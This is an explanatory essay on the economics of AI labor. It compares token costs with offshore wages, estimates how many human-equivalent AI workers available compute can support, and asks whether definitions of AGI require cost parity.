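Competition also makes it hard to keep charging a price based on salary. If an agent can do $10,000 worth of a developer's work with $500 of tokens, a rival can offer the same work for $1,000. The wage limits what a buyer would pay, but how close the price gets to that limit depends on how many sellers can do the job.

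## Is AI still cheaper where wages are low?

AI companies charge nearly the same token prices worldwide, while wages for similar work differ by a factor of ten or more. AI's cost advantage is therefore much smaller in the Philippines, India or Kenya than in the US. AI is still usually cheaper for short, routine tasks. On longer tasks, a local worker can cost less if the model is expensive or needs several attempts.

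### What workers earn and what clients pay

The fullest pay data come from the Philippines, where outsourcing companies answer calls and process paperwork for foreign clients. Workers in the industry earned an average of about 440,410 pesos a year in 2021, according to the Philippine Statistics Authority. In another of its surveys, information and communications staff averaged 43,676 pesos a month in 2024, Sinaking reported in the newspaper BusinessWorld. In a third, software developers, including senior ones, averaged 70,595 pesos a month in 2022, according to Early's *Average Salary in Philippines*. Payscale's *Average Early-Career Call Center Agent with Call Center Operations Skills Hourly Pay* lists 97.44 pesos an hour for new call-center agents in 2025, but Payscale is a pay website, so this figure is less reliable than the official ones.

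TIME reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI had taken home $1.32 to $2 an hour. Large Indian IT companies have for years paid many new graduates starting salaries of roughly 350,000 rupees a year, or about $2 an hour.

Clients pay outsourcing companies far more than these wages, because the price also covers offices, managers, equipment and profit. OpenAI's contracts for the Kenyan work set a rate of $12.50 an hour. The Philippine industry had revenue of $40 billion and about 1.9 million workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). That is about $21,000 per worker, or $10 an hour. Stealth Agents, which sells outsourcing, puts the full cost of a Philippine agent at a similar $13,500 to $20,800 a year, compared with $55,000 to $75,000 for an American one.

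| Work | Year | Dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| New call-center agent, Philippines | 2025 | 1.70 |
| Average outsourcing worker, Philippines | 2021 | 3.65 |
| Information and communications worker, Philippines | 2024 | 4.30 |
| Software developer, Philippines | 2022 | 7.00 |
| Text labeller, Kenya | 2021–22 | 1.32–2.00 |
| New graduate programmer, India | Typical of recent years | About 2.00 |
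| Client's cost, Philippine outsourcing | 2025 | About 10.00 |
| Client's cost, Kenyan text labelling | 2021–22 | 12.50 |

The Philippine wages assume 58 pesos to the dollar and 2,080 paid hours a year.

### The 90-minute task at $3 an hour

In the 90-minute software example, the agent's tokens cost about $1.30. A person paid $120 an hour would cost $180, so the ratio of AI cost to human cost is 0.007. At $3 an hour, the person would cost $4.50 and the ratio would be 0.29.

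Checking the agent's work also gets cheaper when a local worker does it, but the tokens don't. As before, an AI attempt is worth making if its chance of success, *p*, is above (*M* + *R*)/*H*, the cost of the attempt and the check divided by the cost of the human work. If the same worker would do both the check and the task, the wage cancels out of *R*/*H*:

*p* > *M*/*H* + (checking time / working time)

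The table assumes a 15-minute check, which is a sixth of the working time.

| Hourly wage | Human cost | Cost of check | AI cost / human cost | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $180 | $30 | 0.007 | 17% |
| $30 | $45 | $7.50 | 0.03 | 20% |
| $10 | $15 | $2.50 | 0.09 | 25% |
| $3 | $4.50 | $0.75 | 0.29 | 46% |
| $1.50 | $2.25 | $0.38 | 0.58 | 74% |

Below about $1.04 an hour, the agent would cost more than the person even if it never failed.

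At $3 an hour, the model, the caching discount and the number of tokens used can determine whether AI is cheaper than the worker, though they barely matter at American wages. The same tokens cost $3.97 with GPT-6 Astra, or 88% of the worker's pay. With Opus 5.5 and no caching discount, they cost $6.65, which is more than the worker's pay. An attempt that used 30 times as many tokens would cost $39, nearly nine times the worker's pay.

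The savings also depend on where the person checking the work is based. Fifteen minutes of an American developer's time costs about $23.50, over five times what the $3-an-hour worker earns for the whole job. An American client who has to check the agent's work personally, but can trust an offshore supplier to check its own, may save nothing by using the agent.

All of this assumes the cheaper worker also finishes in 90 minutes. A worker who took three hours would cost $9, and the ratio would fall to 0.14.

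### Which human price should the buyer use?

A company that already sends its work abroad saves the offshore price when it automates, even if its headquarters are in New York. For a 12-minute customer service contact, the human cost could be any of these:

| Buyer | Human cost per hour | Human cost per contact | Ratio at a $1 fee | Ratio at 17 cents of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company with its own staff | $29 | $5.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
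| US company with a Philippine supplier | $10 | $2.00 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Philippine employer paying the average wage | $3.65 | $0.73 | 1.4 | 0.23 |

The $1 fee is within the range that sellers charge per resolution, and the 17 cents is the earlier estimate of a seller's token cost. A Philippine employer could therefore lose money by buying resolutions at American prices but save money by building its own agent and paying for the tokens, if it handles enough contacts to cover the cost of engineering.

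The saving on a whole service department shrinks even more. In the earlier example of 100 contacts, an AI that resolved the 60 easier ones at $1 each cut the total cost from $600 to $420, or by 30%. If an offshore supplier handles the same contacts for a third of the price, the original total is $200. The AI's fees are still $60 and the 40 harder contacts cost $120, for a total of $180 and a saving of 10%. At $2 per resolution, the company would pay $240, which is $40 more than without the AI.

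If an outsourcing company bills by the hour and AI halves the hours, its revenue from that work also halves. A company that charges by the result can keep part of the saving. Ammachchi (2026), in *AI Pushes Philippine BPO Industry Beyond Hourly Billing*, reports that Philippine suppliers are moving away from hourly billing.

### Some languages need more tokens

Language models split text into tokens, which are based on common sequences of characters in a large sample of text. English dominates most of these samples, so a common English word is often one token, while a word in Tamil or Amharic may be several. Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

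Newer vocabularies have reduced the gap between English and other languages. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, its sample greeting took 31 tokens in Hindi, down from 90 with the previous vocabulary, and 24 in English. At that ratio, a support conversation that costs 10 cents in English would cost about 13 cents in Hindi. In the extreme case of a language that takes 15 times as many tokens as English, it would cost $1.50.

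This has little effect on most offshored call-center work, because Filipino agents generally answer American customers in English. It matters more to a company serving local customers, which may pay for extra tokens while saving only a low local wage. At $3 an hour, a 12-minute contact costs 60 cents in wages, so an AI that costs 13 cents per contact is still much cheaper, but one that costs $1.50 is more expensive than the worker.

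### Will AI cost more than offshore agents by 2030?

Gartner (2026) forecasts that by 2030 generative AI will cost over $3 to resolve a customer service request, more than many offshore agents who serve consumers will cost. It expects data centers to become more expensive, AI companies to stop subsidizing their prices, and customers to use AI for harder requests that need more tokens and expensive specialists.

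In *AI's Broken Promise* (Fisher, 2026), Gartner analyst Patrick Quinlan said that, by some estimates, AI companies subsidize their prices by up to 90%, and the newest models use three to ten times as many tokens for similar conversations. He added that buyers often leave out the cost of specialist staff and use more AI than they planned.

Together, these reasons could account for the $3, but only if little offsets them. If a 90% subsidy ended, the tokens for each resolution would cost $1.67 instead of 17 cents, and using three times as many would raise that to $5. But in March, Gartner (2026) forecast that the cost of running a very large model will fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030. If providers passed on the full saving, the $5 would drop to about 50 cents. Gartner doesn't expect them to, and it says agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot. In August, Gartner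 (2026) predicted that the cost of running AI for each multistep job will rise more than fivefold through 2028. A fivefold rise would bring the 17 cents to only 83 cents, so most of the $3 would have to come from staff, software and sellers' margins.

Those costs depend heavily on the buyer's size. If one AI specialist costs as much as a median US developer, $196,000 a year, that adds $1.96 to each resolution at a company that handles 100,000 a year, but about 10 cents at one that handles two million. The forecast is therefore more plausible for small service departments.

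The offshore price is uncertain as well. Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* notes that figures below $3 often count only labor and leave out management, training, quality control and staff turnover. The $10 an hour used above includes what suppliers charge for these, but a 12-minute contact costs $2 only if agents are never idle. If they spend 70% of their paid time on contacts, it costs $2.86. Stealth Agents projects 5.5% pay growth for 2026. If client prices rose that fast until 2030, the $2.86 would become about $3.54, slightly more than an AI resolution at $3.

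Clark also points out that AI and offshore agents may handle different requests, which makes their average costs hard to compare. Matt Nalley, who works for an outsourcing company, told Clark that AI will almost always be cheaper for simple, repetitive requests. Customer Service Manager's *Gartner's AI Cost Prediction Is Wrong* blames contracts that charge by usage and suppliers that collect their fees regardless of the result. Contracts that charge per resolution already avoid part of that problem.

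### What has happened to outsourcing jobs?

Outsourcing in the Philippines was still growing in 2025, when contact centers and related services added about 60,000 workers, bringing the total to 1.68 million. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) puts the increase at 4%. But *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that employment growth is slowing while export revenue keeps rising.

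The industry has also lowered its 2028 employment goal from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million at best. *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) reports that the industry expects revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion that year. If employment and revenue both reach their best cases, revenue per worker would rise 12% in three years, which could reflect more automation, higher prices or more specialized work. The industry association told Newsbytes.PH that its strategy has moved from adding staff toward AI skills and higher-value services (*IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026).

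In India's technology industry, revenue also grew faster than employment in the year to March 2025. Nasscom, the industry association, estimated that revenue grew 5.1% to about $283 billion, while employment grew about 2% to 5.8 million.

In his Straits Times article, the economist JC Punongbayan warns that industry totals can't isolate the effect of AI, because companies can cut some jobs while adding others, and hiring might have been stronger without automation. The lower target also isn't proof of damage from AI. The earlier target of 2.5 million would have required growth of 9.6% a year, while the new best case requires about 4%, close to the 3.7% achieved in 2025.

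American policy is another possible reason for slower hiring. The FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026), a proposal from the US communications regulator, includes limits on the share of calls companies can send to overseas centers. Punongbayan thinks clients might postpone expanding in the Philippines even before any such rule takes effect.

Global data look worse. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) reports that call-center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak and had fallen year over year for eight straight quarters. The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-center jobs grew in line with other office jobs until ChatGPT launched, then stalled or declined while the other jobs kept growing. This comparison is better evidence of an AI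 effect than the Philippine totals, because a general slowdown would have hit both groups of jobs. But it can't separate AI's effect from that of other changes specific to call centers, such as onshoring or better self-service websites.

The Philippine and global figures can both be right if companies are cutting call-center jobs faster in high-wage countries than in the Philippines, or moving some of those jobs there.

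### Do low wages protect these jobs?

The economist Torsten Slok (2026) argues that if AI were displacing office work on a large scale, the effect would appear first in India and the Philippines. He points out that unemployment has kept falling, to about 6% in India and 5% in the Philippines. This is weak evidence, because outsourcing employs only about 4% of Philippine workers. If the industry cut a tenth of its jobs and none of those workers found another, national unemployment would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points. Fortune reports Slok's figure of 2 million Philippine call-center jobs, but that is close to the total for the whole outsourcing industry, including software and finance work.

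The cost argument for protection is stronger. Emily Potosky of Gartner told CX Dive that companies used to replace expensive workers with cheaper technology, but are now considering replacing cheap workers with expensive technology, and that she doesn't know if this will pay off. AI can also make low-wage workers cheaper per task. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped support staff solve 15% more customer problems per hour. That would lower the cost of a $2 offshore contact to $1.74, although the supplier would need 15% more work to keep the same number of staff busy.

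The work that companies send abroad is often the easiest to automate, because it is already remote and suppliers have usually written down the procedures. Hiru News notes that repetitive work is easier both to offshore and to automate, and describes a worker whose company's AI assistant solves problems that would otherwise go to a live agent. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation is starting to replace outsourced tasks in both countries.

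An AI has to succeed more often to compete with low-paid workers, but it also succeeds more often when the work is repetitive. At $3 an hour, an agent needs to succeed 46% of the time on the 90-minute software task. At the same wage, it needs to succeed only 33% of the time on a 12-minute customer service contact that uses 10 cents of tokens and takes two minutes to check. Set-up costs also matter less in call centers. A $500,000 system would never pay for itself in a bakery, but it equals only 2.4% of the yearly cost of 1,000 offshore agents at $21,000 each. Low wages therefore probably protect long, varied jobs better than routine customer service.

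That protection also weakens as AI gets cheaper. A worker who earns $3 an hour costs a fortieth as much as one who earns $120. If the cost of AI for a given task falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman estimated from benchmarks, it falls 40-fold in about 17 months. If it falls 40% a year, as Zhu found for token prices, the same drop takes about seven years.

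## How much computing power does one human-equivalent AI worker need?

However cheap AI becomes, the world's supply of chips limits how much work it can take over. Researchers express that limit in *human-equivalent workers*. One such worker is the amount of AI needed to match a full-time person's output on tasks the AI can do. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million of them. That's roughly 15 workers per H100, an Nvidia processor used as a common unit of AI computing power.

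Epoch AI calls the estimate speculative. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million workers, or from about one to more than 600 workers per H100. Much of that range is due to the lack of an agreed rate for converting computing power into work.

### Three conversions for the same hardware

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's total computing power equaled that of 1.1 million H100 chips. It assumed that about 480,000 of these ran models for users, while the rest trained models and ran experiments. Chips rarely reach full speed when running a model, so Epoch AI assumed they ran at 5% to 30% of their maximum. On these assumptions, OpenAI performed about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day to run models for users.

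The oldest conversion assumes that an AI worker needs as much computing as a human brain. Estimates of the brain's computing are very rough, but 10¹⁵ operations a second is a common figure. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so:

10²⁵ / (10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 116,000 workers

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000.

Another method compares the number of tokens an AI generates with the speed of human thought. Epoch AI estimated from hardware capacity and usage data that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, the hardware could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. It estimated 20 trillion from usage data, by counting 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each and adding a quarter as much again for customers who pay by the token. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19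 trillion by 240,000 gives the equivalent of about 80 million workers.

This estimate treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token of human thought. GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens for translation than one would estimate from a person's thinking time, but more for software work. On METR tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens support 2.4 to 24 million AI workers for a day.

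Epoch AI combined the two token conversions to get its median of 7 million. The table also shows the cost each conversion implies if an H100 costs the $3 an hour assumed earlier and runs all day.

| Conversion | Workers | H100s per worker | Chip cost per hour-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain comparison | 100,000 | 4.8 | $43 |
| METR tasks, 8 million tokens a day | 2.4 million | 0.2 | $1.80 |
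| Combined estimate | 7 million | 0.07 | $0.62 |
| METR tasks, 0.8 million tokens a day | 24 million | 0.02 | $0.18 |
| Human thinking speed | 80 million | 0.006 | $0.05 |

Chip costs in the middle rows are close to the 87 cents per hour-equivalent in the 90-minute software example. If the brain comparison were right, AI would cost about half as much as an American developer and four times as much as a $10-an-hour offshore worker.

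### Why the results differ by a factor of hundreds

The brain comparison gives about 700 times fewer workers than human thinking speed, mostly because GPT-5 uses far less computing than the brain supposedly does. Human thinking speed is about 8.4 tokens a second. Spreading 10²⁵ operations over 19 trillion tokens gives about 530 billion operations per token, so a worker at that speed needs 4.4 × 10¹² operations a second. That is 1/225 of the brain figure. The brain comparison also charges each worker for 24 hours of computing a day, while the token conversions charge for eight hours of work. The two differences multiply to about 680. (Epoch AI says the brain comparison comes out around 500 times below its own estimate, but 100,000 is only 70 times below 7 million.)

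The brain comparison is the weakest of these methods for existing models, because it doesn't account for how much computing those models use. If OpenAI halved the operations GPT-5 needs per token, it could generate twice as many tokens on the same chips, but the brain comparison would still give a count of 100,000. The METR conversion is the most relevant for software, since it compares AI and people on the same tasks, but it provides little evidence about other work.

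Even then, the result depends on which tokens are counted. The agent in the 90-minute example would use 8 million tokens to do eight hours of human work, but only 216,000 of them would be output, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for human thought. Epoch AI's supply figure is for tokens that GPT-5 generates. If many of the tokens in the METR figures are re-read input, the estimate of 2.4 to 24 million workers is too low.

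Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing power at 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, up from 386,000 in 2024. If the model and the share of chips serving users stayed the same, the 7 million workers would become about 11 million.

### Earlier estimates of how many AGIs could run

Researchers had tried similar calculations for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost anything a human professional can. They usually assumed that a developer would train a model and then run copies of it on the same chips.

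In 2023, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of GPT-4 could run at once on the chips used to train it. Training took an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ operations over 115 days, so the chips could perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At 10¹² operations per token, they could generate 3 million tokens a second. Davidson assumed each copy would generate 10 tokens a second, which gives 300,000 copies. He expected about 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

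Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in 2024 that the first AGI might run as perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. He assumed that the cost of a token would stay roughly flat as models improved, and that a person's inner monologue runs at 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of Davidson's rate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected millions of copies of a model, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

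The assumption about the cost of a token matters most. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations over 100 days, about 7,000 times as many as Davidson assumed for GPT-4. The chips can then perform 2.3 × 10²² operations a second. If a worker needs 10 tokens a second, the number of workers could be any of these:

| Assumption about computing needs | Operations per token | Workers |
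|---|---|---|
| Cost per token rises in line with training (at GPT-3's ratio) | 2.2 × 10¹⁷ | 10,500 |
| Each worker needs as much computing as a brain | – | 23 million |
| Cost per token rises with the square root of training | 8 × 10¹³ | 28 million |
| Cost per token stays at Davidson's figure for GPT-4 | 10¹² | 2.3 billion |

The lowest figure is implausible. Developers use part of any extra training compute on more data, which doesn't increase the compute needed to run the finished model. If they increase model size and data in equal proportion, the compute needed per token grows with the square root of training compute, as Davidson assumed.

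Davidson expected GPT-5 to need ten times as many operations per token as GPT-4, which has so far been too pessimistic. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion, less than the figure Davidson used for GPT-4. But GPT-5 writes many more tokens per task because it reasons at length, so an AI worker needs more than 10 tokens a second for some kinds of work. Estimating the computing power a future model will need requires both operations per token and tokens per second, and nobody can measure either yet.

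### Chips shipped through 2027

The Epoch AI study *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) avoids part of this problem by counting agents instead of workers. It defines an agent as one continuously running session of a model. Li and Bye estimated how many AI chips manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

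The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits both numbers. AI chips need this memory to feed data to the processor quickly, and manufacturers can't get enough of it. Li and Bye therefore used projected memory shipments to calculate how many chips the industry could build, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300.

Memory also limits how many agents a chip can run, because the chip has to read a lot of stored data for every token it writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights anyone can download, on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. To write one token for each user, the rack reads the 500 gigabytes of the model itself, plus about 0.28 gigabytes of stored history for each user with a conversation of some 8,500 tokens. The memory can deliver 576,000 gigabytes a second, so:

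time per token = (500 + 0.28 × users) / 576,000 seconds

Going from one user to 800 raises the wait per token from 0.87 milliseconds to only 1.26, because the rack reads the model once for all of them. But it has to read each user's history separately, and an agent with a history of 128,000 tokens adds about 4 gigabytes of data to read at every step. The amount of arithmetic also grows with the length of the history.

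Chips can support far fewer AI workers when each request includes a long history. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could have generated in late 2025, after adjusting its calculation to match real tests. The total was 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. At 0.8 to 8 million tokens per workday, 500 million a second would support 5 to 54 million workers. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) separately estimates that the world's computing power could support 6.8 million workers.

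The AA-AgentPerf benchmark measures how many AI agents a system can run at once without becoming too slow. Nvidia says it replays recorded coding sessions, in which an agent alternates between reasoning and using tools, and sets a maximum wait for the first token and a minimum speed after that. Nvidia's account of the first results gives speed targets of 20 and 60 tokens a second per agent. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that a GB300 chip supported 57.5 agents running the DeepSeek V4 Pro model, and an older H200 chip supported 1.4. Nvidia sells both chips, and the comparison promotes the newer one.

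Li and Bye used benchmarks of DeepSeek V4 Pro to estimate that the chips in their forecast could run about 1.9 billion agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls this the upper bound because it assumes cheap models. With the most capable models, the same chips would run roughly 33 to 170 million agents. If Li and Bye assumed about 57.5 agents per chip, their forecast is for about 33 million GB300-equivalents, each of which could run only one to five agents on the most capable models.

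### From agents to full-time workers

An agent can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. Each agent therefore supplies as many hours as 4.2 employees:

33 million × 168/40 ≈ 140 million workers

The top of the range becomes about 700 million workers, and the number of cheaper agents rises from 1.9 billion to 8 billion. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

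Li and Bye also estimated that if a fifth of the computing served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. A fifth of 33 to 170 million agents, running all year, would supply 58 to 298 billion hours. An agent-hour would then cost $9 to $90, depending on which revenue figure is paired with which number of agents. That range overlaps with prices from actual use, which were $4 to $18 an hour for the OpenClaw agents and $18 to $59 for the ARTEMIS penetration testers.

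An agent that cost $90 an hour and worked only as fast as an American developer would save almost nothing. Most agents work faster than a developer on tasks they can do, so they cost less than $90 for each hour of human work they replace. Epoch AI estimated that cost at $1 to $10 for GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer.

The 2025 and 2026 estimates can't be used to measure how fast the AI workforce is growing, because they differ in scope and method. The 2025 estimate of 7 million workers covers only OpenAI's chips, and its conversion uses how much work GPT-5 does per token. The 2026 estimate of 140 to 700 million covers the whole industry's production over three years, and its conversion uses only hours. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI computing lies outside the leading labs, so a count for OpenAI would be far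 below a world total even if both used the same method.

### How fast is capacity growing?

The total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The computing power sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

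The capacity to run agents has grown faster than either, because newer chips have improved in ways that a count of operations doesn't measure. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index that also includes memory and the links between chips. Li used this index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. In Epoch AI's model of Kimi K2.6, capacity grows 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and a fixed length of history. Over two years, the number of AI workers would grow 12-fold at the 3.4-fold annual rate and 21-fold at the 4.6-fold rate.

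It is unclear whether there will be too few chips or too many. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year. Capacity for long histories was 500 million tokens a second, already within that range, and a lasting shortage could raise the price of AI labor. In October, Li and Bye raised the possibility of a surplus. If the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, well short of the $2.6 to $5.3 trillion that the new chips could earn at current prices. But those prices are likely to fall, so $1 trillion could pay for much more work than it would today.

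### What the counts leave out

These counts apply only to tasks that AI can do. Epoch AI notes that people can do many tasks that current models fail at however much computing they use, so the counts don't imply that 7 million people could lose their jobs. If people still have to do a tenth of every job, each person can cover at most ten jobs, even with unlimited AI workers.

Agents also use computing power on work that fails. If only 15.8% of agents' time produced acceptable work, in line with Claude Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index, the estimate of 140 to 700 million workers would fall to 22 to 110 million. This is a pessimistic case because most routine tasks have higher success rates, but the correction is large for the long projects that make up much of professional work.

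Some counts of AI workers include speed and others don't. At 20 to 60 tokens a second, an agent writes about 2.4 to 7 times as fast as a person thinks. A count based on tokens already includes this, because a faster agent uses more of the day's token supply. Li and Bye's count doesn't, since it compares only hours. AI 2027 also lists speed separately from its count. It forecasts that a leading company in late 2027 will have about 1 million copies running at 50 times the speed of human thought, and its *Compute Forecast* uses both figures to model AI research.

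The advantage also varies by task. 01.me estimates that its 6.8 million digital employees could match 68 to 680 million people at writing code and documents, but would be no faster than people at operating ordinary desktop software. On OSWorld, a test of such work, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 72.7% of tasks and people on 72.4%. Agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps, and later steps took longer than earlier ones.

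But idle time would lower the estimate. The factor of 4.2 assumes that agents have useful work around the clock and never wait for someone to answer a question. If they worked only during office hours, 33 to 170 million agents would supply the hours of 33 to 170 million employees. Data center construction delays could also leave chips unused, and companies need some chips for training and experiments. If a fifth of the computing power ran agents around the clock, they would supply the hours of 28 to 140 million employees.

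Coordination may be the hardest of these to scale. Each extra agent on the same program adds less than the one before, as in the apple-picking model, and people also have to supervise the agents. At Herbold's limit of 16 agents per person, 33 to 170 million agents would need 2 to 11 million full-time supervisors. The 1.9 billion cheaper agents would need about 119 million, which is more than the number of knowledge workers in the United States.

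## Must an AI be as cheap as a person to count as AGI?

Some definitions of AGI require the AI to be as cheap as a person, and others have no cost condition, so the same system could count as AGI years earlier by one definition than by another. A cost condition is useful for predicting effects on jobs and growth, but much less useful for deciding when AI becomes dangerous.

### Definitions without a cost condition

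OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition leaves open whether an AI that does better work at a higher price outperforms a human. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra rejected a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 already met the definition and called for clearer milestones.

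Some definitions of AGI and of high-level machine intelligence are based only on ability. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" ranks systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. A Level 4 system is at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a Level 5 system outperforms everyone, according to the summary in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), sets out the mental abilities that an AGI should match. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, an expert survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that could do most professions at least as well as a typical human.

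Cotra forecasts *transformative AI*, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. In AXRP's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said this captures what people care about without specifying what the AI looks like. Price still matters indirectly, because an AI that few people can afford is less likely to transform the economy. The only cost that Cotra's forecasting method includes is the cost of training. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* describes the method as estimating when training a brain-sized model will be cheap enough for someone to do it. That model could still be very expensive to run.

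### Definitions that require cost parity

*Cost parity* is the point at which AI and human labor cost the same for a task. The expert surveys led by Katja Grace set a slightly higher bar. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) both require machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", so an AI doesn't qualify if people can do even one task more cheaply. The 2017 paper says that machines doing all tasks more cost-effectively would have profound social consequences. The 2024 survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so an AI can qualify even if no company has bought it.

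Tom Davidson's definition of AGI also includes cost, though less obviously. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* defines AGI as AI that can "readily" perform all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. By "readily", Davidson means that companies could profitably switch the task to AI within about a year. The savings therefore have to cover the costs of setting up the AI and reorganizing the work. The surveys don't mention these costs.

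### Definitions that require a quantity of work

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a *superhuman coder* by how much work an AI company can get from it. With 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers. On average, each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The agents have to write the code for experiments but don't have to choose which experiments to run.

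Thirty times as many workers at 30 times the speed do 900 times as much work. Suppose a company has 1,000 research engineers and spends $10 billion a year on computing. The 5% share is $500 million, which has to pay for 900,000 engineer-years of work. That is $556 per engineer-year, or 27 cents an hour, while a median developer costs $94 an hour.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, uses a less demanding milestone called the *Automated Coder*. An AI reaches it if, using 5% of the company's computing, it is as productive as all the company's coders working without AI. In the same example, the $500 million of computing has to match the output of only 1,000 engineers, so the AI could cost up to $240 for each hour of an engineer's work. An AI could therefore qualify while costing more than twice as much as a median developer, although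 AI companies pay their engineers far more than the median.

A 2026 update from the AI Futures Project describes the Automated Coder as the level of AI at which the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The same group's *TED-AI* (top-human-expert-dominating AI) must be able to automate 95% of US remote jobs. It must be able to do any tenth of them at once, though not all of them, using half of the country's AI computing. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* sets a similar milestone for AI research, in which 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast replace each human researcher.

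### An expert at $5,000 an hour

Imagine an AI that matches the best human experts at everything but costs $5,000 per hour-equivalent.

| Definition | Cost condition | Does the AI qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | None stated | Yes, if "outperform" refers to quality |
| Levels of AGI | None | Yes |
| Transformative AI | None, but it needs a huge impact | Unclear |
| Grace's surveys | Cheaper than workers at every task | No |
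| Davidson's AGI | Profitable to use for every cognitive task | No |
| Automated Coder | Matches all the company's coders on 5% of its computing | No |
| Superhuman coder | 30 times as many agents at 30 times the speed, on 5% of its computing | No |
| TED-AI | Any tenth of the jobs on half of US AI computing | No |

In the example company, $500 million buys 100,000 hours of this AI's work, as much as 48 engineers do in a year, but the Automated Coder has to replace 1,000. The AI falls even further short of TED-AI. If 50 million Americans had jobs that could be done remotely, using it for a tenth of the required 95% of those jobs would cost about $49 trillion a year, more than the whole US economy produces.

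### OpenAI's o3 and the $4,560 puzzle

OpenAI's o3 model reached a high score on the ARC-AGI-1 test at far above human cost. Each puzzle in the test requires the solver to work out a rule from a few examples of colored grids. In December 2024, a preview version of o3 scored 87.5% on 100 unpublished puzzles, at about $4,560 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize, which runs the test, had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so o3 cost roughly 900 times as much.

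The cost was high because o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, using about 57 million tokens per puzzle. With six attempts, it scored 75.7% at $26 per puzzle, still five times the human price. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the test's original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

ARC Prize thought o3 was not AGI because it still failed some very easy tasks, not because it was expensive. It called o3's high cost uneconomical and expected the cost to fall soon.

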